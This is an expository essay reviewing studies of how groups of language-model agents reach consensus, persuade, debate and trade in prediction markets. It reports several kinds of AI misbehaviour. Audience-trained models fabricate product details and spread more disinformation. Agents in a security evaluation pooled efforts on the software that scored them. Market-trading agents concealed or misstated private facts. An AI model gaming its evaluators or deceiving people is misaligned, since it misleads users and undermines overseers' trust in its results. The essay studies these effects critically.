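In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly models follow a majority when neither option is better. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, but the ten models it tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 or earlier.

Each group consisted of copies of one model, split evenly between two opinions named with arbitrary letters. The software picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

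Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and β is the "majority force". If the group is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, just as it would by copying one member at random. An agent with β = 3 joins it 77 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. Below β = 1, majorities tend to shrink. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires β to be above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

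For most models, β fell as groups grew. Agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. The figures for the biggest groups are less certain, because GPT-4 Turbo had only one run with 1,000 agents.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to how well a model reads a long list. An agent recognises a majority of 75 to 25 in a list of any length, but gets worse at detecting a slight majority as the list grows. If this explanation is right, agents might agree in much larger groups when the software gives them the totals. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and they think the decline depends on the social framing of the question.

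These experiments can't tell us whether majority-following makes groups more accurate, since neither opinion was right. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, went on to test nine models on 100 pairs of opinions with real content, so the agents had preferences of their own. A preference adds a term h to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

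The two forces can conflict. In an invented example with β = 3 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its preferred option 77 per cent of the time, and the group normally settles on that option. But if 99 per cent of the group already holds the other option, an agent switches to the preferred one only about 1 per cent of the time, so the group stays where it is. If the preferred option is correct, the group can stay on a wrong answer that most of its members would have rejected had the group been evenly divided.

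In the experiments, groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured gender self-identification over classification by biological sex when they started evenly split. When 90 per cent of the agents started out favouring classification by biological sex, virtually every group kept that position. Given a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running the same model always returned to renewables. A group could get stuck in the position opposed to its preference on more than 60 per cent of the pairs of opinions tested with Gemma, 60 per cent with Gemini and 30 per cent with ChatGPT. The study calls these groups "misaligned", but many of the choices are political and have no correct answer. The results show that a group can depart from its members' preferences, which may or may not take it further from the truth.

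Temporarily adding agents to a group can have a lasting effect. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, whose opinion was fixed, to a group of 50, and the original 50 kept the new opinion after the 35 were removed. The abstract refers to small numbers of adversarial agents, but these 35 made up about two fifths of the enlarged group. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

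### How group size turns a slight bias into a certainty

Agents may also learn what others think from a series of meetings, without ever seeing the whole group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. Agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of two words. Each gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups in which the models made the choices directly.

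The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them chosen because they reveal social biases. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Yet when groups reached agreement, they settled on "African" 59.9 per cent of the time with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. A model with no initial preference can still respond more readily to past successes with one word than with the other. Lucky early matches can outweigh this tendency in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the tendency determines the outcome.

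Extra agents in the naming game bring no new evidence, as extra independent votes would, so they only make the model's bias more certain to prevail. The outcome can even contradict the agents' initial preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual preferences, yet with two of the models, groups settled on "her", and with the other two, they settled on "his". Testing one agent or a small group may therefore reveal little about what a large group will do. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

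All the agents in these groups ran on the same model, and any agent could meet any other. Agreement may be harder when agents have only a few contacts. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), 24 agents met at random, and with most models they settled on one of ten names by the fifteenth round. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) reports that on two types of network, the typical group had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups had settled on one. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in agreement to the networks alone.

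### When a few agents get most of the attention

A network shows which messages an agent could read, but an agent with limited attention may use only some of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, give a formula for the influence of agent j on agent i:

Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/w) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/w), with sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼπⱼ.

Here Wᵢⱼ is agent j's share of the messages that reach agent i, and πⱼ is agent j's standing in the network, which is high if widely read agents read j's messages. Multiplying the two gives a score sᵢⱼ. A smaller attention width w gives more of the influence to the peer with the highest score. For example, an agent might have three peers with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At w = 1, each peer's share of the influence equals its score. The first peer's share rises to 81 per cent at w = 0.3 and falls to 39 per cent at w = 3.

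Liu and colleagues then measure how much of the group's evidence is reflected in its final estimate. If the estimate gives weight qᵢ to agent i's initial evidence, the effective sample size is 1/Σqᵢ². This is 100 when a hundred agents have equal weight, and 1 when one agent has all the weight. They prove a limit for a simplified model in which agents repeatedly average the beliefs they read. If one agent has the highest score for all the others and attention is narrow enough, the effective sample size is at most 8, even in a group of a million.

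Wide attention is better, but some agents' evidence can still count more than others'. If links run both ways and agent i has dᵢ of them, the effective sample size approaches (Σdᵢ)²/Σdᵢ² as w grows. For 100 agents in a ring, with two links each, it is 100. For a hub linked to 99 agents that hear from nobody else, it is about 4, because the hub's evidence reaches everyone directly while the others' reaches the group only through the hub.

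In a version of the HiddenBench decisions, the researchers gave each of 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B a different clue and placed a confident but wrong agent at the hub. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points in this task and by 61 points in Werewolf, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden opponent. When the researchers removed the misleading source, narrow attention no longer caused a collapse.

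The width w was a setting in the researchers' software, which selected the peers whose messages each agent saw. The experiments therefore show what happens when a system sends everyone the same few messages, but not how a language model divides its attention among messages it has already received. The models were also small and several generations old.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on each agent's influence. The penalty rises whenever an agent takes more than an equal share of the group's attention and falls when it takes less. In the HiddenBench groups with narrow attention, adjusting the penalties repeatedly during the discussion raised accuracy from 10 to 61 per cent. In Werewolf, with fewer rounds to adjust them, accuracy rose only from 5 to 18 per cent.

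Equal influence is ideal if all the agents have equally good evidence, as the theorem assumes, but it wastes some of an agent's knowledge if that agent is much better informed than the others. Liu and colleagues found that groups solving a colouring puzzle, in which agents had to coordinate with their neighbours, made fewer errors with stronger models at the centre of the network than at the edge. So a designer should give reliable agents more influence if they can be identified, and equal influence is safer if they can't.

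### Learning whom to trust

An agent might identify its reliable peers from their past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models do this without special help. A model saw five earlier questions that one peer had answered correctly and the other incorrectly, then a new question with both peers' answers. They then trained small models on these tasks, rewarding only correct final answers.

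They then changed how the peers behaved on the new question. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5-3B when it could also read the peers' reasoning on that question.

| Test | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Peers behave as before | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Reliable peer is wrong, unreliable peer is right | 81.1% | 89.2% |
| Both peers are wrong | 48.7% | 32.4% |

Reversing the peers' roles changed the model's accuracy only slightly, whereas it would have greatly reduced accuracy if the model had relied on their records. This suggests that the model mostly judged the new answers on how convincing they looked. Yet when both peers were wrong, it did worse than it would have done alone. When it saw only their final answers, without the reasoning, it scored 5.4 per cent in mathematics and 12.2 per cent in programming.

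Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two stages. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It then gets the profile with the new question and answers, but not the history. Even before training, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 56.7 to 67.6 per cent in mathematics and from 66.2 to 74.3 per cent in programming. The researchers could then reward the model separately for naming the reliable peer. With the full method, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed one with 30 billion that ignored the history, and leading commercial models scored close to 100 per cent.

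These scores partly reflect how easy the peers were to tell apart. An agent that finds a peer who is always right has solved the whole task, but real records are noisier. If one peer is right 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the better one will be ahead after five questions only 64 per cent of the time, and the worse one will be ahead 14 per cent of the time. A peer's record in one subject may not predict its accuracy in another, and a dishonest agent could build up a good record before exploiting it. An agent that has learned to trust records is also more likely to be misled when a previously reliable peer makes a mistake.

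How the agent decides who was right also matters. The history, as Zhou and colleagues define it, contains past questions and the peers' answers but no answer key. An agent that marks those answers itself may overrate peers that share its mistakes, as the models in Kim, Garg and colleagues' study did. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models a similar problem among scientists who trust evidence less when it comes from colleagues with different beliefs, and finds that communities can split into camps that stop learning from each other. In simulations reported in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), discounting neighbours' evidence delayed agreement on the truth. Trust based on past answers is safer when a check from outside the group, such as a test that a program passes or fails, settles which answers were right.

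## Does competition for an audience favour true ideas?

Holmes's marketplace argument needs at least four steps: people hear rival claims, scrutiny exposes the false ones, audiences reward the claims that survive, and producers respond by seeking the truth. If any step fails, the most popular claim may not be the true one.

### Do rival claims get a hearing?

*Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), starts from a statistical argument for letting everyone speak. A rational listener who receives enough independent, informative evidence will come to believe the true claim. This argument supports having many sources, but they need not come from competitors. Several newspapers that reprint the same wire story give readers no more evidence than one of them would, while a single newspaper could consult every source itself. Copies of one language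 model are like the newspapers that share a wire story, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Competition helps more when somebody wants to hide a fact. Gentzkow and Shapiro simplify a model by Besley and Prat in which a government tries to bribe N news firms to drop a damaging story. If one firm prints it, everybody finds out. A firm that prints it alone earns the whole revenue R, so each bribe must be at least R. If suppressing the story is worth V to the government, it can pay each firm at most V/N, so it can suppress the story only if V/N ≥ R. For example, if the story would earn 1 million dollars and suppressing it is worth 5 million, the government can bribe five firms but not six. Competition is less effective against threats, because the government never has to carry out a threat that deters every firm, so the threat may work on any number of them.

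The outcome in this model depends on how many firms decide independently. A thousand agents that run on one company's AI model may count as a single firm if the company controls what they will argue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that when both sides of a dispute rely on the most capable systems, the developers could tilt the outcome by choosing which positions their systems will defend. The model also assumes that one publication reaches everybody, which may not happen among agents that read only a few of their peers.

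### Can audiences spot false claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI persuades people, using 18,978 text conversations in four experiments. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved them about 14 points towards the position it argued for. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them 8.3 points. Debaters who were coached moved them 9.7 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

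The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Earlier experiments summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that messages dense with facts mattered more than personalisation or larger models.

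Persuasiveness was not closely tied to accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. The study compared only 13 groups and did not vary accuracy experimentally, so these figures do not prove that accuracy makes no difference. But they give no sign that the audience was filtering out falsehoods, and people who receive more than two claims a minute have little time to check them.

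The effects went beyond stated opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

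Audiences may judge better whom to believe if they find out afterwards who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had argued for the right answer every time and others for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, which Jones and colleagues do not treat as a real difference.

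Arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers. But Jones and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose. In a preliminary test, participants got 47 per cent of the two-option questions right, about what they would get by guessing. People who know so little about a subject have little to check an argument against, so arguing for the truth might give a bigger advantage on subjects they know well.

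AI audiences have some of the same weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues' small models, for example, accepted convincing but wrong answers. But if its designer provides the tools and enough computation, an AI reader can run a program or open a cited document to check every claim it receives, which few human readers have the patience to do.

### Do audiences reward truth?

Even an audience that can recognise the truth may prefer something else. Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, examine the thesis that people will possess more truth if market forces alone regulate speech. They object that this misunderstands competitive markets, which at best supply efficiently what consumers want, and consumers need not want truth. If readers prefer flattering stories, an efficient market will supply those.

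Real markets in information can also drive out careful work. Buyers usually agree to a price before they know what a message will say, and Goldman and Cox add that buyers may be unable to judge whether it is true even after receiving it. Suppose a careful report costs 7 to produce and is worth 10 to a reader, while a careless one costs 1 and is worth 2. If readers cannot tell them apart and half the reports are careful, a report is worth 6 on average. Readers will not pay the 7 that a careful report costs, so careful producers leave the market. Only careless reports remain, although readers would have paid 8 for a careful one. In 1970, George Akerlof described this process in the market for used cars.

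Gentzkow and Shapiro offer the best reply to this objection. They accept that competition gives consumers what they want, but argue that much distortion comes from producers and that competition can curb it. In the 1870s, newspapers reported that a company called Crédit Mobilier had bribed congressmen, most of them Republicans. Republican papers first dismissed the story as slander, but eventually reported as many of the key facts as Democratic papers did. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the Republican editors feared losing credibility because some of their readers would learn the facts elsewhere.

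Competition also lets readers compare sources. If a town's only newspaper misses an important story, its readers may never know, so the paper gains little by investigating. If a rival prints the story, readers can see that the first paper missed it.

When the distortion comes from readers' own tastes, the effect of competition depends on why they like news that agrees with them. Some may believe that sources which agree with them are more accurate. They will lose trust in such a source if a rival proves it wrong, which gives the source a reason to be careful. Readers who enjoy hearing their opponents criticised may not mind if the source is wrong. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled readers who like to have their beliefs confirmed. In their model, when readers share a belief, competition lowers prices but every newspaper slants its stories the same way. When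 readers disagree, newspapers take more extreme positions to attract different groups, although someone who read all of them could still form an unbiased view.

The reply therefore works only if a producer loses enough when it is caught. Suppose an exaggeration wins a producer g extra customers, but there is a probability q that it is exposed and the producer loses L customers. On average, the producer gains by exaggerating whenever g is greater than qL. If it would win 6 customers and lose 40 if exposed, it gains on average if the chance of exposure is below 15 per cent. An agent that can start again under a new name has little to lose from exposure, so even a high chance of being caught may not deter it.

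Goldman and Cox's objection is weaker for an audience of agents, because their designer can instruct them to value accuracy and can give them feedback on who was right. People have their own tastes, and they often never learn which source misled them. But instructions do not guarantee that a model will choose accurate messages over ones that merely sound good.

### What do producers learn from an audience?

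El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what language models learn when their only reward is an audience's preference. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches based on Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles.

The model wrote two messages about each item. Twenty simulated people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a different biography, commented on both messages and chose their favourite. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to reproduce the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning that had led to it. Text feedback also trained it to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it why a message succeeded.

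The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on 1,024 new items in each task. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against their sources for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback, which was usually the more successful method.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
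|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Trained models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements (up from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama) and encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often in social media posts. Undesirable content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of content, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Only Llama's disinformation on social media fell. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention.

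The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Its misleading sales pitches rose by 39.6 per cent, or about four more pitches in 1,024. The abstract also reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

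It is also unclear how much of the increase the audience caused. Qwen made more misleading sales pitches after training but won almost no more customers, so its audience is very unlikely to have been rewarding deception. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, which doesn't separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of further training. A model trained on messages picked at random might also have become less accurate.

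Some of the results changed when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. The trained models still won more contests, and misleading sales pitches rose by 18 per cent on average and populism by 19 per cent. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise in misleading sales pitches and populism than for a general rise in falsehood.

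One test suggests that the simulated customers' tastes resembled those of real people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same share as in the simulation. El and Zou did not run this test for elections or social media.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated people saw only the two messages. Without the product description, biography or article, they could not catch an invented detail. They never learned afterwards that a pitch had misled them, and neither message criticised the other. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from audience approval when scrutiny and reputation are missing. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. But they point out that AI assistants may increasingly do people's shopping, and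 the simulated customers used to train a seller would then be close to its real market.

Producers may also study the judge instead of the question. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents that communicated with each other in a July 2026 security evaluation pooled their efforts on the software that scored them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

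### Does it help if rivals argue before the same judge?

In a debate, each side can point out the other's mistakes before the judge decides, whereas El and Zou's sellers never had to answer each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models defend different answers to a question over several rounds. They repeated debates with the answers swapped between the debaters so that neither answer benefited from the order of speaking. This kind of debate informs an outside judge, while the debates that Choi and colleagues tested were a way for agents to combine their own answers.

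Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. If the debaters on both sides become more persuasive and the judge is right more often, the extra skill must help the true answer more than the false one. Jones and colleagues found little such advantage, but their participants heard only one adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants also talked to only one persuader. A false claim may do worse only when somebody attacks it. The studies differ too much in their judges, questions and models to confirm this, and Khan and colleagues' models are now several generations old.

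Economic theory gives clearer conditions. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1986 result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that a listener will always learn the truth if two conditions hold. At least one informed speaker must want the listener to believe the truth, whatever it turns out to be, and the listener must hear every speaker. No speaker has to be neutral. If Democratic papers always want to expose Republican scandals and Republican papers Democratic ones, a reader of both will learn about all of them.

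Results of this kind also depend on whether claims can be checked. Suppose ten agents offer to write software, and their past programs passed 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 per cent of their tests. Each agent can publish its record or stay silent, but cannot forge it. If all are silent, a customer will expect the average, 55 per cent, so every agent with a better record gains by publishing it. The average of the remaining five is then 30 per cent, so those with 40 and 50 per cent publish too. This continues until only the worst agent is silent, and the customer can infer its record. But if agents can forge their records without being caught, they will all claim 100 per cent and the customer learns nothing. Goldman and Cox stress that this chain of disclosures requires verifiable information and penalties for lying, and they doubt that these conditions are common.

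A debate with assigned sides meets the first of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions by design if one of the two answers is right. If both are wrong, neither debater has a reason to mention the right one. Open competition has the same problem when all the producers gain from the same falsehood. For example, research agents whose funding depends on the importance of their field might compete fiercely over findings while none questions whether the field matters. Adding another competitor of the same kind would not help. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that even when the speakers' interests differ, the theory does not show that another competitor always improves the listener's beliefs.

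Getting an audience to hear every speaker is often harder, because news readers can choose the sources they like. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare this to a trial in which half the jury hears only the prosecution and the other half only the defence. The designer of an AI judge can require it to read both sides before it decides, though each additional side uses more of its attention.

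## Can bets and prices pool what different agents know?

El and Zou's sellers lost nothing when they invented a detail, because their audience never found out. But when an agent bets, by stating a probability or staking money on an outcome, its reward depends on what happens. When several agents bet on the same question, the price can also combine their evidence without any of them explaining it, much as Hayek thought the price of tin did.

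### Paying for honest probabilities

A reward scheme can easily encourage bad forecasts. Suppose a sponsor gives an agent p points if an event happens and 1 − p points if it doesn't, where p is the probability the agent stated. An agent that thinks the event is 70 per cent likely does best by exaggerating, because it expects 0.7 points if it says 1 but only 0.58 if it says 0.7.

A scoring rule is a formula that sets the payment for a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if an agent maximises its expected payment by stating the probability it believes. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Its choice of p affects only the second term, which is zero only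 when p = q, so the Brier score is proper. If q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, pays b ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred and b sets the size of the payments. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

A sponsor that scores every agent separately still has to combine their forecasts. If a hundred of the agents are copies of one model, the sponsor pays for the same knowledge a hundred times.

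### One trade in Hanson's market

The economist Robin Hanson turned the logarithmic rule into a market. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes his logarithmic market scoring rule as a sequence of forecasts in which each trader replaces the current price with a new one and receives the new price's score minus the old one's.

Traders buy shares that pay 1 if a given outcome occurs. They buy from software that always offers a price, so nobody has to wait for another trader to take the other side. If traders hold qᵢ shares in outcome i, the software computes

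C = b ln(Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b)),

and a purchase costs however much it raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b)/Σₖ exp(qₖ/b), which can be read as a probability.

Take a yes/no question with b = 100 and no shares sold. Both prices are 0.5, and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who wants to raise the price of yes to 0.8 must buy 138.6 shares, which raises C to 100 ln 5, or 160.9. The purchase costs 91.6. If the answer is yes, the shares pay 138.6 and the trader gains 47.0. If it is no, the trader loses the 91.6. A trader who believes yes is 80 per cent likely does best by stopping at exactly that price:

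| New price of yes | Gain if yes | Loss if no | Expected profit at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.8 | 160.9 | 14.8 |

The sponsor covers the traders' combined winnings. According to *LOPMM* (2026), its loss is b ln(closing price / opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that occurs. Since no price can exceed 1, the sponsor of this market can lose at most 100 ln(1/0.5), or 69.3, however many agents trade. An agent that agrees with the current price has no reason to trade, so a hundred copies with the same evidence cost the sponsor no more than one.

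The rule also affects how much work agents do. Suppose a test would change an agent's belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The agent can expect to earn 19.3 by running the test and trading on the result, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that. The sponsor can draw effort towards the questions it cares about by raising b, but doubling b doubles both this reward and the sponsor's maximum loss. A second agent that runs the same test after the first has traded earns nothing, even if its result would be a useful check.

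### Trading on private facts

Prices pool evidence only if traders can work out what earlier trades reveal. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this in 4,076 small markets that used Hanson's rule with b = 100. Three language-model traders took turns trading on whether a company would make a large profit. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether its sales in a certain country exceeded a target, and each fact had a 50% chance of being true. All the traders knew how the facts determined the answer, but each saw only some of the facts.

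In one version, each trader had seen one of the three facts, and the answer was yes only if all three were true. If the first trader's fact is true, the other two are both true with probability 0.25, so the trader should move the price to 0.25. It would have moved the price to 0 if its fact had been false, so the second trader can infer that the first fact is true. If the second trader's fact is also true, it should raise the price to 0.5. The third trader can then raise the price to 1 if its fact is true too. The price now reflects all three facts, although no trader has announced what it saw.

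The table compares the median final price in Galanis's January 2026 markets with a plain average of the traders' separate beliefs. The averages are calculated from each version's rules, assuming that every trader reasons correctly from the facts it has seen.

| Rule and true state | Average of separate beliefs in the right answer | Median final price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if at least two facts are true; all three are | 0.75 | almost 1 |
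| Yes only if all three are true; two are | 0.83 | almost 1 |
| Yes only if all three are true; all three are | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Yes only if exactly two are true; all three are, and each trader has seen two | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The market's lead over the average forecast was largest in the third version, where no trader's fact was enough to make the right answer likely. An average can't exceed the highest forecast in the group, so averaging can't combine complementary facts. In the fourth version, a trader has to infer something from an earlier trader's decision to leave the price alone, and the median market ended no better than a coin toss. Some markets did much worse than the median. In 30 per cent of the January markets in the fourth version, the final price of the right answer was below 0.1.

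In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the first three versions, but in the fourth only 17 per cent of markets ended within 0.1 of the truth, compared with 19 per cent before. Confident errors fell to 10 per cent, and two thirds of the markets finished near 0.5. Calibration therefore improved, but a price of 0.5 doesn't help anyone make a decision.

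The traders could have solved every version by posting their facts, but allowing public comments, as half the settings did, made no detectable difference to accuracy. Their comments were usually much shorter than their private notes, and they concealed or misstated their facts more often in the harder versions. A trader that reveals a fact before trading on it gives away its profit. The agents in He and colleagues' study had no such reason to hide facts, and they did best when they exchanged them. A designer who controls all the agents may therefore do better by having them share their evidence. Markets make more sense when agents have different owners and would otherwise keep their evidence to themselves.

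Agents can also bet without a running price. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which each agent submits a forecast and a wager w. Once the outcome is known, the agent receives w(s − s′ − cw), where s is its own score, s′ is a score for the other agents' forecasts and c is a constant. Its best wager is the lead it expects over the others, s − s′, divided by 2c, or zero if it expects to do worse than they do. Its forecast and wager don't affect s′, so it still does best by forecasting honestly. The group's forecast is an average weighted by the wagers, which gives more influence to agents that expect to know more.

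Luo and colleagues tested this on questions about medical research with eight copies of a small medical model, one of which received the relevant abstract. A copy was right 63 per cent of the time without the abstract and 88 per cent with it. A plain average of the eight forecasts was right 67 per cent of the time and the weighted average 87 per cent. The copies had learned from past payments when to bet. A central system trained to choose a model for each question did equally well if it could see which copy had the abstract, so the bets were useful mainly for conveying information that no controller had. The advantage was much smaller when four different models answered without private information. On medical exam questions the weighted average scored 81 per cent, against 80 for the best single model, and on general knowledge it did slightly worse than the best model.

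### Market prices and forecasts of real events

Prices have also beaten averages of AI forecasts on real events. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market price had a Brier score of 0.176 (lower is better), while the mean forecast of four models scored 0.219. A blend that gave the models only 20 per cent of the weight scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the price alone. But a plain average is not the strongest alternative to a market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a plain average of independent AI forecasts is much better than a single forecast, and that adding an agent to investigate their disagreements improves substantially on the average.

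Part of the market's advantage is that its traders have more information. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), every model without access to search did worse than the market, but the leading agents roughly matched it when they had full access.

An agent can also match a market by copying it. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four agents' forecasts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with market prices, and that all four picked the same result in 92 per cent of matches. Averaging such forecasts with the price mostly counts the same evidence twice. If many traders were agents like these, the price could stop reflecting new evidence, as choices do in a cascade. These comparisons are also between existing markets and a few agents, so they don't show how much the agents would gain by trading with one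 another.

### What makes a price misleading

Software traders existed before language models. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes early artificial markets in which each trader was just a budget and a simple betting function. In any market, a price can only reflect evidence that at least one trader has, and copies of one model have much the same evidence and make similar mistakes.

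Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B in a market that used Hanson's rule. The two-answer questions were designed to attract common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so by the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r) the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. Increasing the number of traders from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

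Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model favour the kinds of answer that people or other models have rated highly. In one open model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent but raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. By the same formula, ten copies were worth 1.9 independent forecasters before this stage and 1.3 after it. The correlation between different models was 0.40. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44 but did not clearly improve accuracy. The questions focused on misconceptions, which may exaggerate the problem. The agents were also overconfident, and a fixed formula turned their stated confidence into bets, so a better trading strategy might have produced better prices.

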